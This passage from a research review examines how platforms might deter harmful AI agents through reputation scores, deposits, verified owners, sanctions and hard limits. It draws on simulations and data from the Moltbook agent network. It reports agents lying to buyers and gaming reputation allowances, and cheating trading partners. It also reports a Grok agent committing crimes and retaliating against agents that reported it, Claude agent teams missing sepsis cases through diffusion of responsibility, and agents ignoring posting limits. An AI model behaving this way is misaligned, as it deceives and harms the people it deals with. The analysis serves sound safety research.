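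Explaining the rule in advance was also less effective than the note. When the agents' instructions in every round included the rule that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, about half of the added claims were still false, compared with 6% to 31% with the note. This suggests that a message linking a specific loss to a recent change may reduce false claims more than a general policy does. The platform could send that message with the new rating, although an agent's owner could filter it out.

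A seller can exploit the allowance by lying just enough to stay below it. In theory, a seller that calculates this perfectly does little harm, about 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the harm rises to 0.125 if mistaken complaints become four times as common. When Yang and colleagues told language models to try this, the models lied too much and lost their reputations. The penalty fails if misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones.

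These results come from a simulation in which a formula generated the complaints. No one has yet tested the penalty on a live platform. No seller in the simulation organised false complaints against a rival, and the researchers left collusion between sellers for future work. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and KnownLieBench found that some newer ones lie far less under commercial pressure. Three of the eight authors work at companies, two at Springbrand in Hangzhou and one at Microsoft.

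### Returning under a new name

The seller with a reputation of 0.50 could also open a new account, and it would gain by doing so if new accounts start above 0.50. The platform could start everyone at 0.50, but honest newcomers would then lose sales while they build up a record. At the recovery rate in the example, they would need eight rounds to reach 0.95.

When accounts are easy to open, a good reputation is also easy to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies ERC-8004, a public system that records AI agents' identities and ratings on blockchains. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorised operator can rate it, but an owner can get around that rule by opening another digital wallet. By May 2026, more than 170,000 agents had registered on the three blockchains studied, but on each one at most 15% had both a valid registration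 file and a working service.

The researchers asked what it would take to raise an agent's average rating above 90 out of 100. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of perfect ratings it needs is:

k = n·(90 − m)/(100 − 90), rounded up

For example, an agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four perfect ratings. The typical agent in the study needed one, and submitting it cost between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain.

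Xiong and colleagues found signs of large-scale manipulation. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, because their wallets had received their first funds from a common source. This evidence is circumstantial, since a shared source doesn't prove that reviewers worked together. But at least 98% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task, so there was little reason to trust them anyway.

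Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting ratings only from agents that can show they did business together. They would also limit each owner's total influence, rather than each account's, and use the median rating, which a single extreme value can't move far. These measures would make fake reviews more expensive, but a determined owner could still pay its own agents for real transactions.

Another approach is to limit how much anyone can lose to fake accounts. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system in which each agent limits how much it trusts the agents it knows. A payment to a stranger has to pass through a chain of these trust limits. If honest agents have extended only $20 of trust to a fraudster's accounts, they can have at most $20 at risk at any time. The fraudster can't raise that limit by creating thousands more accounts that vouch for each other.

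In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, losses stayed within the limit. Every new provider, honest or not, has to pay for its first connection. The system also depends on somebody choosing a starting group of trustworthy agents.

### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

A valuable reputation gives an agent something to lose, but it also brings in more customers to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this conflict mathematically. In the model, an agent has a reputation score and a measure of how much evidence supports it, called maturity. Both attract customers, so a score of 0.9 with almost no track record brings in much less business than the same score with a long one.

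In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee or steal some of the money that customers have entrusted to it. If it steals, it loses some or all of its reputation and starts again from a worse position. The payoffs in the current period are:

- honest work: f·v − a·κ·v − cost of effort
- cheating: (θ − κ)·v − K

The volume of business is *v*, the honest fee is a share *f* of it, and the agent can steal a share θ. K is a fixed cost of cheating, such as the expense of setting up a new identity. The platform can require a deposit equal to a share κ of the agent's business, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. Locking up that money costs the agent *a* per unit each period, because it can't use the money elsewhere.

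The agent also considers the future. If β is the value today of one unit of money in the next period, a steady fee of *f* is worth f/(1 − β) in total. When reputations change very slowly and there is no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if:

θ > f/(1 − β)

In other words, each extra dollar of business is worth more to steal from now than to earn fees on forever.

The table shows an example using values from Gatta and colleagues, converted to dollars. The agent can steal 70% of its business or earn a 6% fee. Cheating has a fixed cost of $50, after which the agent restarts with only $10 of business per period. Money in the next period is worth 90% as much as money now, and locking up the deposit costs 3% per period. For simplicity, honest work takes no effort and reputations change only when the agent cheats.

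| Business per period | Deposit | Cheat once, then restart | Stay honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | none | $165 | $180 |
| $1,000 | none | $655 | $600 |
| $1,000 | 10% | $555 | $570 |

Without a deposit, the agent stays honest while its business is small and cheats once it handles more than about $446 per period. A platform that trusted it because of its long, clean record would be trusting it just when it stood to gain from cheating. If the agent were more patient and valued money in the next period at 95% of money now, $1,000 of business would be worth $1,200 in honest fees and cheating wouldn't pay.

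People also misbehave before they leave a market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that eBay sellers receive 44% more negative feedback before they exit.

### Deposits

A 10% deposit is enough to keep the larger agent honest in the example, and the minimum is about 8%. Gatta and colleagues also give a simpler threshold that ignores future income:

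κ = (θ − f − K/v_max)/(1 − a)

Here v_max is the most business an agent can attract. In the example, this gives a deposit of 61%. The deposit can be much smaller when an agent expects to stay in business, because the agent then also has future fees to lose. A platform that hosts short-lived agents would need a deposit closer to the higher figure.

In the model, a larger deposit never increases the effort an honest agent puts into its service and may reduce it, because the deposit makes future business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore suggest requiring only as much as is needed to prevent cheating. Paying interest on deposits would also help.

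A bigger problem is that the platform can take a deposit only after somebody establishes that the agent cheated, which the model assumes always happens. In the example, locking up a deposit indefinitely costs an honest agent 30% of the deposit's value, because 3% per period is worth 0.03/(1 − 0.9) in total. If the platform can prove fewer than about 30% of thefts, a deposit hurts the honest agent more than the cheat, and a larger deposit increases the difference.

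Deposits are more promising when the buyer can prove what went wrong. Lei and colleagues simulated a market where sellers' agents could attach a deposit, or "warrant", to a claim about quality. A buyer who found the claim false could pay a small fee to challenge it and collect the deposit. Suppose a product advertised as high quality sells for $10, and costs $6 to make well or $2 to make badly. Lying earns the seller an extra $4, so a deposit above $4 makes lying less profitable than honesty if every misled buyer challenges the claim. If only half do, the deposit has to exceed $8.

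With ratings alone, the sellers' agents exploited the system. Warrants reduced deception and improved the overall outcome, even when messages put the sellers under financial pressure. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and the simulation revealed a product's true quality after each purchase. A warrant could work for a claim that a jacket is waterproof, but would do less for a claim that cotton is organic, which most buyers can't test.

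### Verified owners

A platform can also tie each agent to a person or company whose identity it has checked. In the dollar example, the larger agent would stay honest without a deposit if the fixed cost of cheating rose from $50 to about $105. A verified owner could face such costs through legal liability or the loss of its other accounts. Banning the owner permanently would add little, because the restarted business is worth only about $5 when a new account can't rebuild its reputation, as the example assumes. If accounts could recover quickly, a permanent ban would matter much more.

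Keeping the same identity isn't enough to keep an agent honest if it also keeps most of its reputation after cheating. Gatta and colleagues compared agents that restart from almost nothing after a bad review with agents that continue under the same name. Cheating was generally more attractive to those that kept their name, because much of their track record survived. A long history can therefore protect a cheat unless the platform gives serious misconduct more weight than an ordinary bad rating.

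Verifying who owns each agent is useful even when the platform can't prove that a claim was false. The platform can then attach a complaint-based score to the owner, so the seller with a reputation of 0.50 would still have it after launching a new agent. But the platform has to turn away agents whose owners can't or won't identify themselves, which an open system like ERC-8004 was designed to avoid.

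## Does punishing a harmful agent change its behaviour?

Deposits and reputation scores influence an agent through the business it could lose later. A more direct approach is to let participants punish each other, which often works for people. In a common experiment, four people each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each person gets back 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot. After seeing what the others gave, each person can pay 1 token to take 3 tokens from somebody else.

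*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) found that people heavily punished free riders even though it cost them money and brought no material benefit. The further someone fell below the group's standard, the harsher the punishment. *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) found that cooperation flourished when people could punish and broke down when they couldn't. It attributes the punishment mainly to negative emotions towards free riders.

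### Who pays to punish?

If three members of the group each contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider finishes with 44 tokens, 12 more than if it had also contributed all 20. To make free-riding unprofitable, the others have to take more than 12 tokens from it, which costs them at least 5 tokens if they can only spend whole ones.

If the free rider then contributes in the next round, each of the other three gains 8 tokens. A lone punisher ends up 3 tokens ahead, but the two members who did nothing end up 8 ahead. Everyone would therefore rather leave the punishing to someone else, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. Anger seems to help people overcome it, but an agent instructed to maximise its own points has no obvious substitute for anger.

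### Agents that could choose a group with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 from the recipient. The instructions didn't give the agents a goal.

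The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
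| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Llama contributed about as much as people did, but it overwhelmingly used rewards, while people mostly used punishment. GPT-4o almost always joined the group with sanctions and then punished nobody. The power to punish therefore can't fully explain why these models cooperated. They may have chosen that group because they were already inclined to cooperate.

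Punishment also lowered payoffs. If nobody punishes, each agent earns 52 tokens under full cooperation and 40 if everyone free-rides. Each punishment takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. Llama would have earned about 51 tokens from contributions alone, but punishment reduced its payoff by more than 4 tokens per round, and it finished behind GPT-4o despite contributing more. With its high reasoning setting, o3-mini contributed a fair amount but finished below 40, so its agents earned less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

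Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. That fits o1-mini, which contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. But o3-mini with medium reasoning always chose the group with sanctions and always contributed more than 5 tokens. The researchers ran o3-mini with high reasoning only once, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current reasoning models.

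### Punishment that agents seem to ignore

Punishment had no benefit in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). Teo had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, play the four-player game with and without a punishment stage. In human experiments, the chance to punish raises the average contribution in the final round by about 12 tokens, from 3 to 15. Adding the punishment stage lowered the models' contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

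Teo's explanation comes from level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps ahead they reason about each other. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. People adjust as a game unfolds, but Teo argues that the models recognise the type of game, adopt a level of play that fits it, and keep to that level. The models' contributions did stay flat or rise over ten rounds, whereas people's usually decline. If an agent doesn't revise its behaviour in response to what happens, a penalty is unlikely to change it.

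Poorly targeted punishment may also have contributed, since models of some sizes punished generous players more than stingy ones. This wasn't revenge, because being punished in one round barely predicted punishing in the next. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

This working draft covers one family of fairly old, small models. Its software recorded a punishment of zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the agents may have tried to punish more than was recorded. Teo notes that much larger models in other research, unlike these, adjust their behaviour at the end of a game.

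### Cooperation can rise while the group gets poorer

Punishment can make a population more cooperative but still leave it worse off. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) shows this in a mathematical model of 50 players who tend to copy whoever earns more. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

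Some players cooperate and also pay 1 to reduce a defector's payoff by δ. With δ at 3, the payoffs are:

| Encounter | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cooperator and defector | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Punisher and defector | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each punishment lowers the pair's total by 4. If an agent later cooperates with a cooperator instead of defecting, that pair's total rises by only 1, so one punishment has to prevent four such defections to make up for the loss of 4.

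Han and colleagues compared this with a population where some cooperators give up 1 unit of payoff to reward other cooperators. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but rewards usually produced higher total payoffs. Harsher punishment, with the punisher still giving up the same amount, often reduced total payoffs further, because defectors never disappeared and each punishment did more damage.

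They also modelled an institution, such as a platform, that pays for the incentives itself. Equally efficient rewards and punishments then produced the same amount of cooperation, but rewards left the population better off under a much wider range of conditions. A moderate penalty was often best. When the institution could impose 3 units of punishment for each unit it spent, total payoffs peaked at a penalty of about 1.6, with about 80% cooperation. A larger penalty increased cooperation but reduced total payoffs.

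The comparison somewhat favours rewards between players, because a reward that takes 1 from the giver and gives the recipient 3 creates value, which a cash payment can't do. The model also treats everything a defector loses as gone, whereas a platform that collects a fine can pass the money to the victim. The warning applies better to suspensions, lost work and time spent on disputes, which benefit nobody.

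### Sanctions and a court in a simulated market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, the market simulation in which mediation came first, also tested several kinds of punishment. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. Producing a unit lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and consuming a needed unit raised it by 3, so agents had to barter. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

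The market ran for 200 rounds under each rule. The first 50 rounds had no hostile agents. The researchers then added programs that always cheated, until there were 16. The table shows the average total payoff of an honest agent.

| Rule | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator completes trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut off trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 1,288 |
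| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 852 |
| Agents punish each other | 189 | 685 |

Under the last rule, an agent could pay 1 to anonymously take 3 from another agent. In the court, filing a complaint cost 1. A guilty agent paid 5, and 3 of that went to the victim. An agent that filed an invalid complaint paid another 2.

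The researchers argue that agents left punishment to others, and that the fees discouraged victims from going to court. That can't be the whole explanation, because if agents had ignored the two options, their payoffs should have been close to those with communication only. Instead they were 35% to 40% lower in the first 50 rounds, before any hostile agent had arrived. Honest agents may have been punishing and suing each other, or the extra options may have distracted them from trading. Chance could also account for some of the gap, since each rule was run only once.

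The regulator was the only form of punishment that did better than communication alone, but only by about 7%. The mediator, which made cheating impossible in the trades it handled, did far better. The regulator watched for cheating and other warning signs, and responded first with a warning, then with fines of 2, 4 and 6, and then with a three-round suspension. No agent had to pay for enforcement or decide whether to report anyone, so the second-order free-rider problem didn't arise. The regulator also produced the most equal payoffs of any rule.

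### A town where the software could refuse a crime

*Guardrails Between Agents*, by David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin, offers the most direct comparison of punishment and prevention. In each of its 79 main runs, ten agents lived in a simulated town for two or three days of game time. They could talk, work, vote, make proposals, punch, intimidate, rob and commit arson. All ran on the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because Grok agents had been extremely violent in another group's earlier simulation.

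The first of the four studies tested whether recording agents' conduct is enough to deter crime. Every action left a digitally signed entry that nobody could alter, but offenders faced no penalty. Crime stayed at roughly its usual level. When the software blocked the four criminal actions, there were no crimes, although one town still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

In the second study, crime paid. It raised an agent's "Influence", which determined its wages. The researchers ran each of four rules five times:

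- no enforcement
- sanctions with uncertain proof, where a reported crime led to a sanction about as often as police in New South Wales bring a case for that offence
- sanctions with certain proof, where the signed record confirmed every true report
- prevention, where the software refused every criminal action

One agent, Anchor, had a profile telling it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The table separates its crimes from everyone else's.

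| Rule | All crimes | Anchor's crimes | Other agents' crimes | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 0 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 | 249 | 18 | 17 |
| Sanctions, certain proof | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crime was higher with sanctions than without them, entirely because of Anchor. Conflict was the goal set in Anchor's profile, and in its written reasoning Anchor treated a report against it as more conflict. The sanction may therefore have served Anchor's goal, much as a rejected pull request gave MJ Rathbun material for a blog post.

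The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when sanctions existed, and fewest when proof was certain. Since few sanctions took place, the agents were probably responding to the rule itself, which their instructions described. That would be ordinary deterrence, but the numbers are small and vary widely. With certain proof, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123.

#### More reports, same offender

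Agents in the second study had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. The third study let them report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. 42% of reports led to a sanction when proof was uncertain, compared with 92% when it was certain. The other 8% of reports under certain proof didn't match any real crime. Agents committed 154 crimes in total with uncertain proof and 118 with certain proof. Agents other than Anchor committed 28 and 11 of these, respectively.

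Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 86% of the crimes. After a sanction, the typical offender committed another crime within one game hour. Seven of the eight sanctions that were not followed by another crime came just before the simulation ended, so those agents may have run out of time to reoffend.

Crime may have been worthwhile even for an agent that weighed the gain against the expected penalty. Intimidation earned 80 Influence, and a proven report carried a penalty of 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 when proof was certain and 34 when it was uncertain, both below 80. Certain proof would have made intimidation unprofitable only if victims and witnesses had reported more than 38% of cases. Anchor's indifference to sanctions suggests that it would have continued even then.

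Reporting also seemed to be dangerous. After proven reports, offenders in the second study committed 61 crimes against the agents who had reported them, and offenders in the third committed 32. The researchers call these crimes retribution. But Anchor constantly attacked other agents, and 25 of the crimes happened in a single run, so the totals alone don't show that reporting made an agent a target. Prevention avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on agents reporting crimes.

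#### When the platform cheats

In the first three studies, every agent could trust the software that ran the town. For the fourth, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations and put the one that included Anchor in charge of the platform. In one version, that organisation was honest and its software blocked every crime. In another, it let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and regularly filed false reports against its rivals' agents.

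| Host | Crimes | True complaints upheld | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest organisation | 0 | none needed | none filed |
| Cheating organisation | 71 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| No single host, one organisation cheats | 0 | none needed | 0 of 55 |

In the last version, an action took effect only if every organisation other than the agent's own accepted it, and another organisation had to confirm any accusation. These results follow from the design, as the researchers acknowledge, so they mainly confirm that the software worked. The design also gives each organisation a veto over the others' agents, which a cheating organisation could use to block legitimate actions. The study didn't test this.

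When the host cheated, agents from the two honest organisations kept filing complaints that went nowhere and didn't fight back. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed removing an agent that belonged to the cheating organisation. The researchers had expected them either to stop complaining or to fight back. Platforms probably can't count on agents to notice unfair enforcement and correct it.

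All of this evidence comes from one model, with three to five runs per rule and no tests of statistical significance. Deterrence might work better in a town without an agent like Anchor. The researchers also designed the record-keeping system they were testing, although they registered their predictions in advance and published all their data. The software could block only actions it could recognise, so agents could still lie, insult others or plot against them in ordinary messages. The researchers didn't count these messages, so runs with no recorded crimes could still have included harm.

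### Why agents don't correct each other

Peers can punish harm only if one of them notices it and decides to act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why AI agents often don't, even when they share a goal and have nothing to gain from staying quiet. It built on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that teams of agents can behave less ethically than one agent working alone.

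In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the task tested which goal the agents would sacrifice. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager split it among eight coders.

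Teams of agents missed more sick patients than single agents did. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower as a team than as a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

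Srinivasan and colleagues checked whether any agent in the sepsis runs tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across all the models, a single agent caught cases at a rate 24 points higher than a team, but the difference was only 4 points after accounting for these three behaviours. Agents in teams tended to finish their own piece and leave the overall result to others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

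The analysis probably makes that explanation look somewhat stronger than it is. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours with access to each run's final result, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

In the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close it either. Putting one coder in charge of safety and letting it change anyone's code worked much better. The most reliable approach combined this safety lead with a written statement of the safety goals, which seemed to make the other agents more cautious.

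All the agents were Claude models working for a single owner, so unrelated agents on a platform may behave differently. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a platform can rely on its users' agents to police each other. The platform could instead give an agent the job of checking the overall outcome and the authority to stop a transaction or remove a post.

### Should the owner pay?

Anchor's behaviour depended more on its profile than on anything that happened to it. An agent's owner can rewrite its profile, so a penalty on the owner falls on someone who can remove the cause of the harm. Owners also have something to lose, even when their agents don't respond to losses.

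A fine on owners works only if the platform can find them. Suppose harmful conduct earns an owner *g*, the platform can prove a fraction *p* of cases, and it can trace a fraction *q* of the responsible accounts to someone who can pay. The fine deters a self-interested owner if:

fine > g / (p·q)

If the gain from harm is $10, and the platform proves one case in three and can trace half the accounts, the fine has to exceed $60 to deter it. Verifying every owner would halve that to $30, but no fine is large enough if the platform can't trace anyone.

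To trace harm to an owner, a platform first needs a reliable record of which account did what. Signed actions can provide this, but a signature may identify only the company that made the agent. ChatGPT Agent's signature, for example, doesn't by itself identify the customer who gave the instructions. So the platform also needs a verified link between the account and a person or company. To protect owners with good reasons for anonymity, it could keep that link private unless a serious complaint succeeds.

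Showing that the owner was at fault is harder still. The owner of MJ Rathbun claimed not to have read the attack on Scott Shambaugh before the agent published it. That claim could have been checked against saved instructions and a log of the owner's messages. A platform could instead hold owners responsible for whatever their agents do, even when the owners aren't at fault. That requires less evidence and gives owners a reason to supervise their agents, but careful owners would sometimes be penalised for failures they couldn't have foreseen.

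Fining owners also makes false accusations more harmful. The cheating host upheld 55 false reports, each of which led to a sanction against an innocent agent in a game. On a real marketplace, the same reports could have cost rival companies money. Owners would need a way to see the evidence and appeal to someone other than the platform that accused them.

Responsibility is less clear when several owners' agents work on the same job. In a law-journal blog post, Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability rules now being written assume a single agent, while companies increasingly combine agents from different suppliers. If the eight coders in the sepsis task had belonged to eight companies, each company could have shown that its coder completed its part as instructed. A platform could avoid some disputes over liability by requiring one owner to accept responsibility for the whole job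 before it begins and to put down a deposit large enough to cover a likely claim.

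## What happened on a social network made for AI agents?

Most of the evidence so far comes from games and simulations. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, offers a live test of whether votes, rules and other agents' objections improve conduct. Agents write posts in topic communities called "submolts", comment on each other's posts, and vote them up or down. An agent's "karma" is a running total of the approval its content has received. People can read the site but, in principle, only agents can post.

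### How agents take part

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days, up to 9 March. They report that owners usually run their agents on OpenClaw, a free framework that works continuously on the owner's computer. An agent registers by sending Moltbook a single request, and its owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The agent then installs skill.md, a file with instructions to visit the site regularly. On each visit it downloads another file, heartbeat.md, and follows a checklist to read the feed and perhaps comment or post. Agents visited about every four hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February.

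Moltbook's operator therefore writes part of each agent's instructions, and can change that part for every agent at once.

Registered accounts greatly outnumber active ones. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.6 million registered agents on 12 February, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found only about 121,000 that had posted by 9 March. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 93% had been silent for more than two days when the data ended. Two days is a short absence, but such a high share suggests many agents had left for good. Reputation and sanctions work mainly by affecting an agent's future on a platform, so they have little effect on agents that soon leave.

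The site attracted interest from Meta, the owner of Facebook. It seems to have stayed busy after March. In the October 2026 version of their study, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia count more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

### Votes and karma

Agents on Moltbook rarely used votes to express disapproval. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, and that the 6.7 million comments had only 1,084 downvotes in total. Downvotes made up 0.6% of the votes on posts, compared with a typical 10% to 20% on Reddit.

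The researchers conclude that votes were unrelated to quality, but their evidence is indirect. They found almost no correlation between a post's upvotes and its length (0.063, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) or whether it contained a link (0.018). Neither is a good measure of quality, and nobody rated the posts for accuracy or usefulness.

The ten accounts that produced the most harmful material received proportionally fewer downvotes than the average account in the same sample. They received 368 upvotes for every downvote, while the average account received about 189.

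Vote totals from the first few days look unreliable. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers posts from before 1 February, including one with 316,857 upvotes, although only 12,684 agents had by then written a post or created a community. The highest total in Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger collection is 7,858. Either the platform later removed votes or the larger collection missed the most popular early posts. Many of those posts promoted cryptocurrencies, often in the voice of a king demanding loyalty.

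Jiang and colleagues found some disapproval that seems well aimed. A post that dared agents to run a command from the internet drew 100 downvotes and few upvotes. However, another post, whose title apologised for tricking agents into upvoting it, drew 121 downvotes but also plenty of upvotes.

The checklist explains part of this pattern. It included instructions to look at the feed and consider commenting, and half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds. Moltbook recommended upvoting in a reference file but didn't add it to the checklist until March. Karma had no value outside the site, so an agent had little reason to pursue it unless its owner gave it one. Moltbook is therefore better evidence of how agents follow instructions than of how they respond to incentives.

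### Six changes to the rules

Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to find the dates of six changes, then compared behaviour before and after each one. They usually looked at seven days on either side, but had only four days of data after the last change.

| Date (2026) | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | Comment timing | no visible effect | no visible effect |
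| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts that got a comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| 8 February | First-day limit of 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | Actions per new agent on its first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February | No crypto promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser rules on following others | Posts flagged as spam | 8.3% | 15.6% |
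| About 1 March | A new checklist that discourages needless posts | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

Comparisons like these are called natural experiments because the researchers didn't make the changes. They are most convincing when a similar group is unaffected, but each of these changes applied to the whole site. Several also came within days of each other, so the period used to measure one change often included another.

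#### Limits on new agents

First-day activity fell by 88% after the February limits, but new agents' posts hardly changed, falling from an average of 3.78 to 3.57. The average could not have exceeded three if the software had held every new agent to three posts in the period measured, so either enforcement was incomplete or the researchers' "first day" differed from the platform's.

Nearly all the decline was in comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4, far below the limit of 20. The limit alone could have caused this drop only if a few newcomers had been writing almost all the comments.

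Another possible explanation is that different kinds of agents were joining. The number of new agents in the comparison rose from 24,478 before the limits to 68,629 afterwards. In those same days, posts from a scheme called mbc-20, in which agents created tokens by posting short pieces of code, flooded the site. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 356,389 such posts on 9 February, 96% of that day's total. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data also show a surge, but with a lower peak of about 149,000 posts a day, on 11 and 12 February. An agent that joined to create tokens had no need to comment, with or without a limit.

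#### The ban on crypto promotion

Crypto posts in the main community fell by 83% after the ban, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that the community's total fell from about 59,400 posts a day to 11,700, and that posts on other subjects, which the ban didn't cover, fell by about 79%.

If crypto's share of posts had stayed at 40.5%, there would have been about 4,700 crypto posts a day after the ban instead of 4,167. By that estimate, the ban reduced crypto posts by roughly 560 a day, and the general decline in posting accounts for the rest of the drop, about 19,000 a day. The ban also came just after the token flood, when crypto posting would probably have fallen anyway.

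The share fell further, to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, so agents may have followed the ban more closely over time. It then rebounded to 53.1%.

#### The puzzle

The 25 February change seems to have backfired. Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the proportion flagged as spam nearly doubled. But Moltbook loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused these increases.

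The puzzle may have held back much of the extra material. The share of posts marked as verified fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, and most of the rest were pending. The number of verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. If pending posts stayed hidden, as the instructions said they would, readers saw little of the surge. Zerhoudi and colleagues report spam among all submitted posts, but the rate among verified posts would be a better test of the puzzle. Many posts from before the change also carry a "verified" label, so some form of checking may have begun earlier.

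A maths puzzle is a strange defence against spam, because a spammer's language model can do arithmetic as well as anyone else's.

#### The new checklist

The March checklist told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. Agents were still posting more than before 25 February, so part of the decline may have been the previous week's surge wearing off.

The same checklist made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of discussions in which the original author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The checklist also included an instruction to upvote whatever the agents genuinely enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell slightly. Newer comments had less time to collect votes, which may hide some of the effect.

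### Do hard limits work better than guidance?

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance doesn't. This fits the results from the simulated town, where software that refused criminal actions stopped them completely. Moltbook gives the claim much weaker support, because it is often unclear which rules the software enforced.

The crypto ban and the advice against needless posting were each a sentence in an instruction file, but the researchers group both with the hard constraints. If a rule counts as hard because behaviour changed after it, the claim that hard constraints change behaviour can't be wrong. The advice against needless posting is guidance when rules are classed by how they worked, and it preceded one of the largest changes in the data.

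Some of Moltbook's apparently hard limits clearly failed, seemingly because they existed only in the instructions and agents could ignore them. On 31 January, Moltbook's files set a maximum of 100 comments a day, but Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts posted 118,199 comments between them on 5 February, about 30,000 each. The documentation also allowed only one post every 30 minutes, yet Jiang and colleagues found that an agent called Hackerclaw had published 4,535 nearly identical posts, often less than ten seconds apart.

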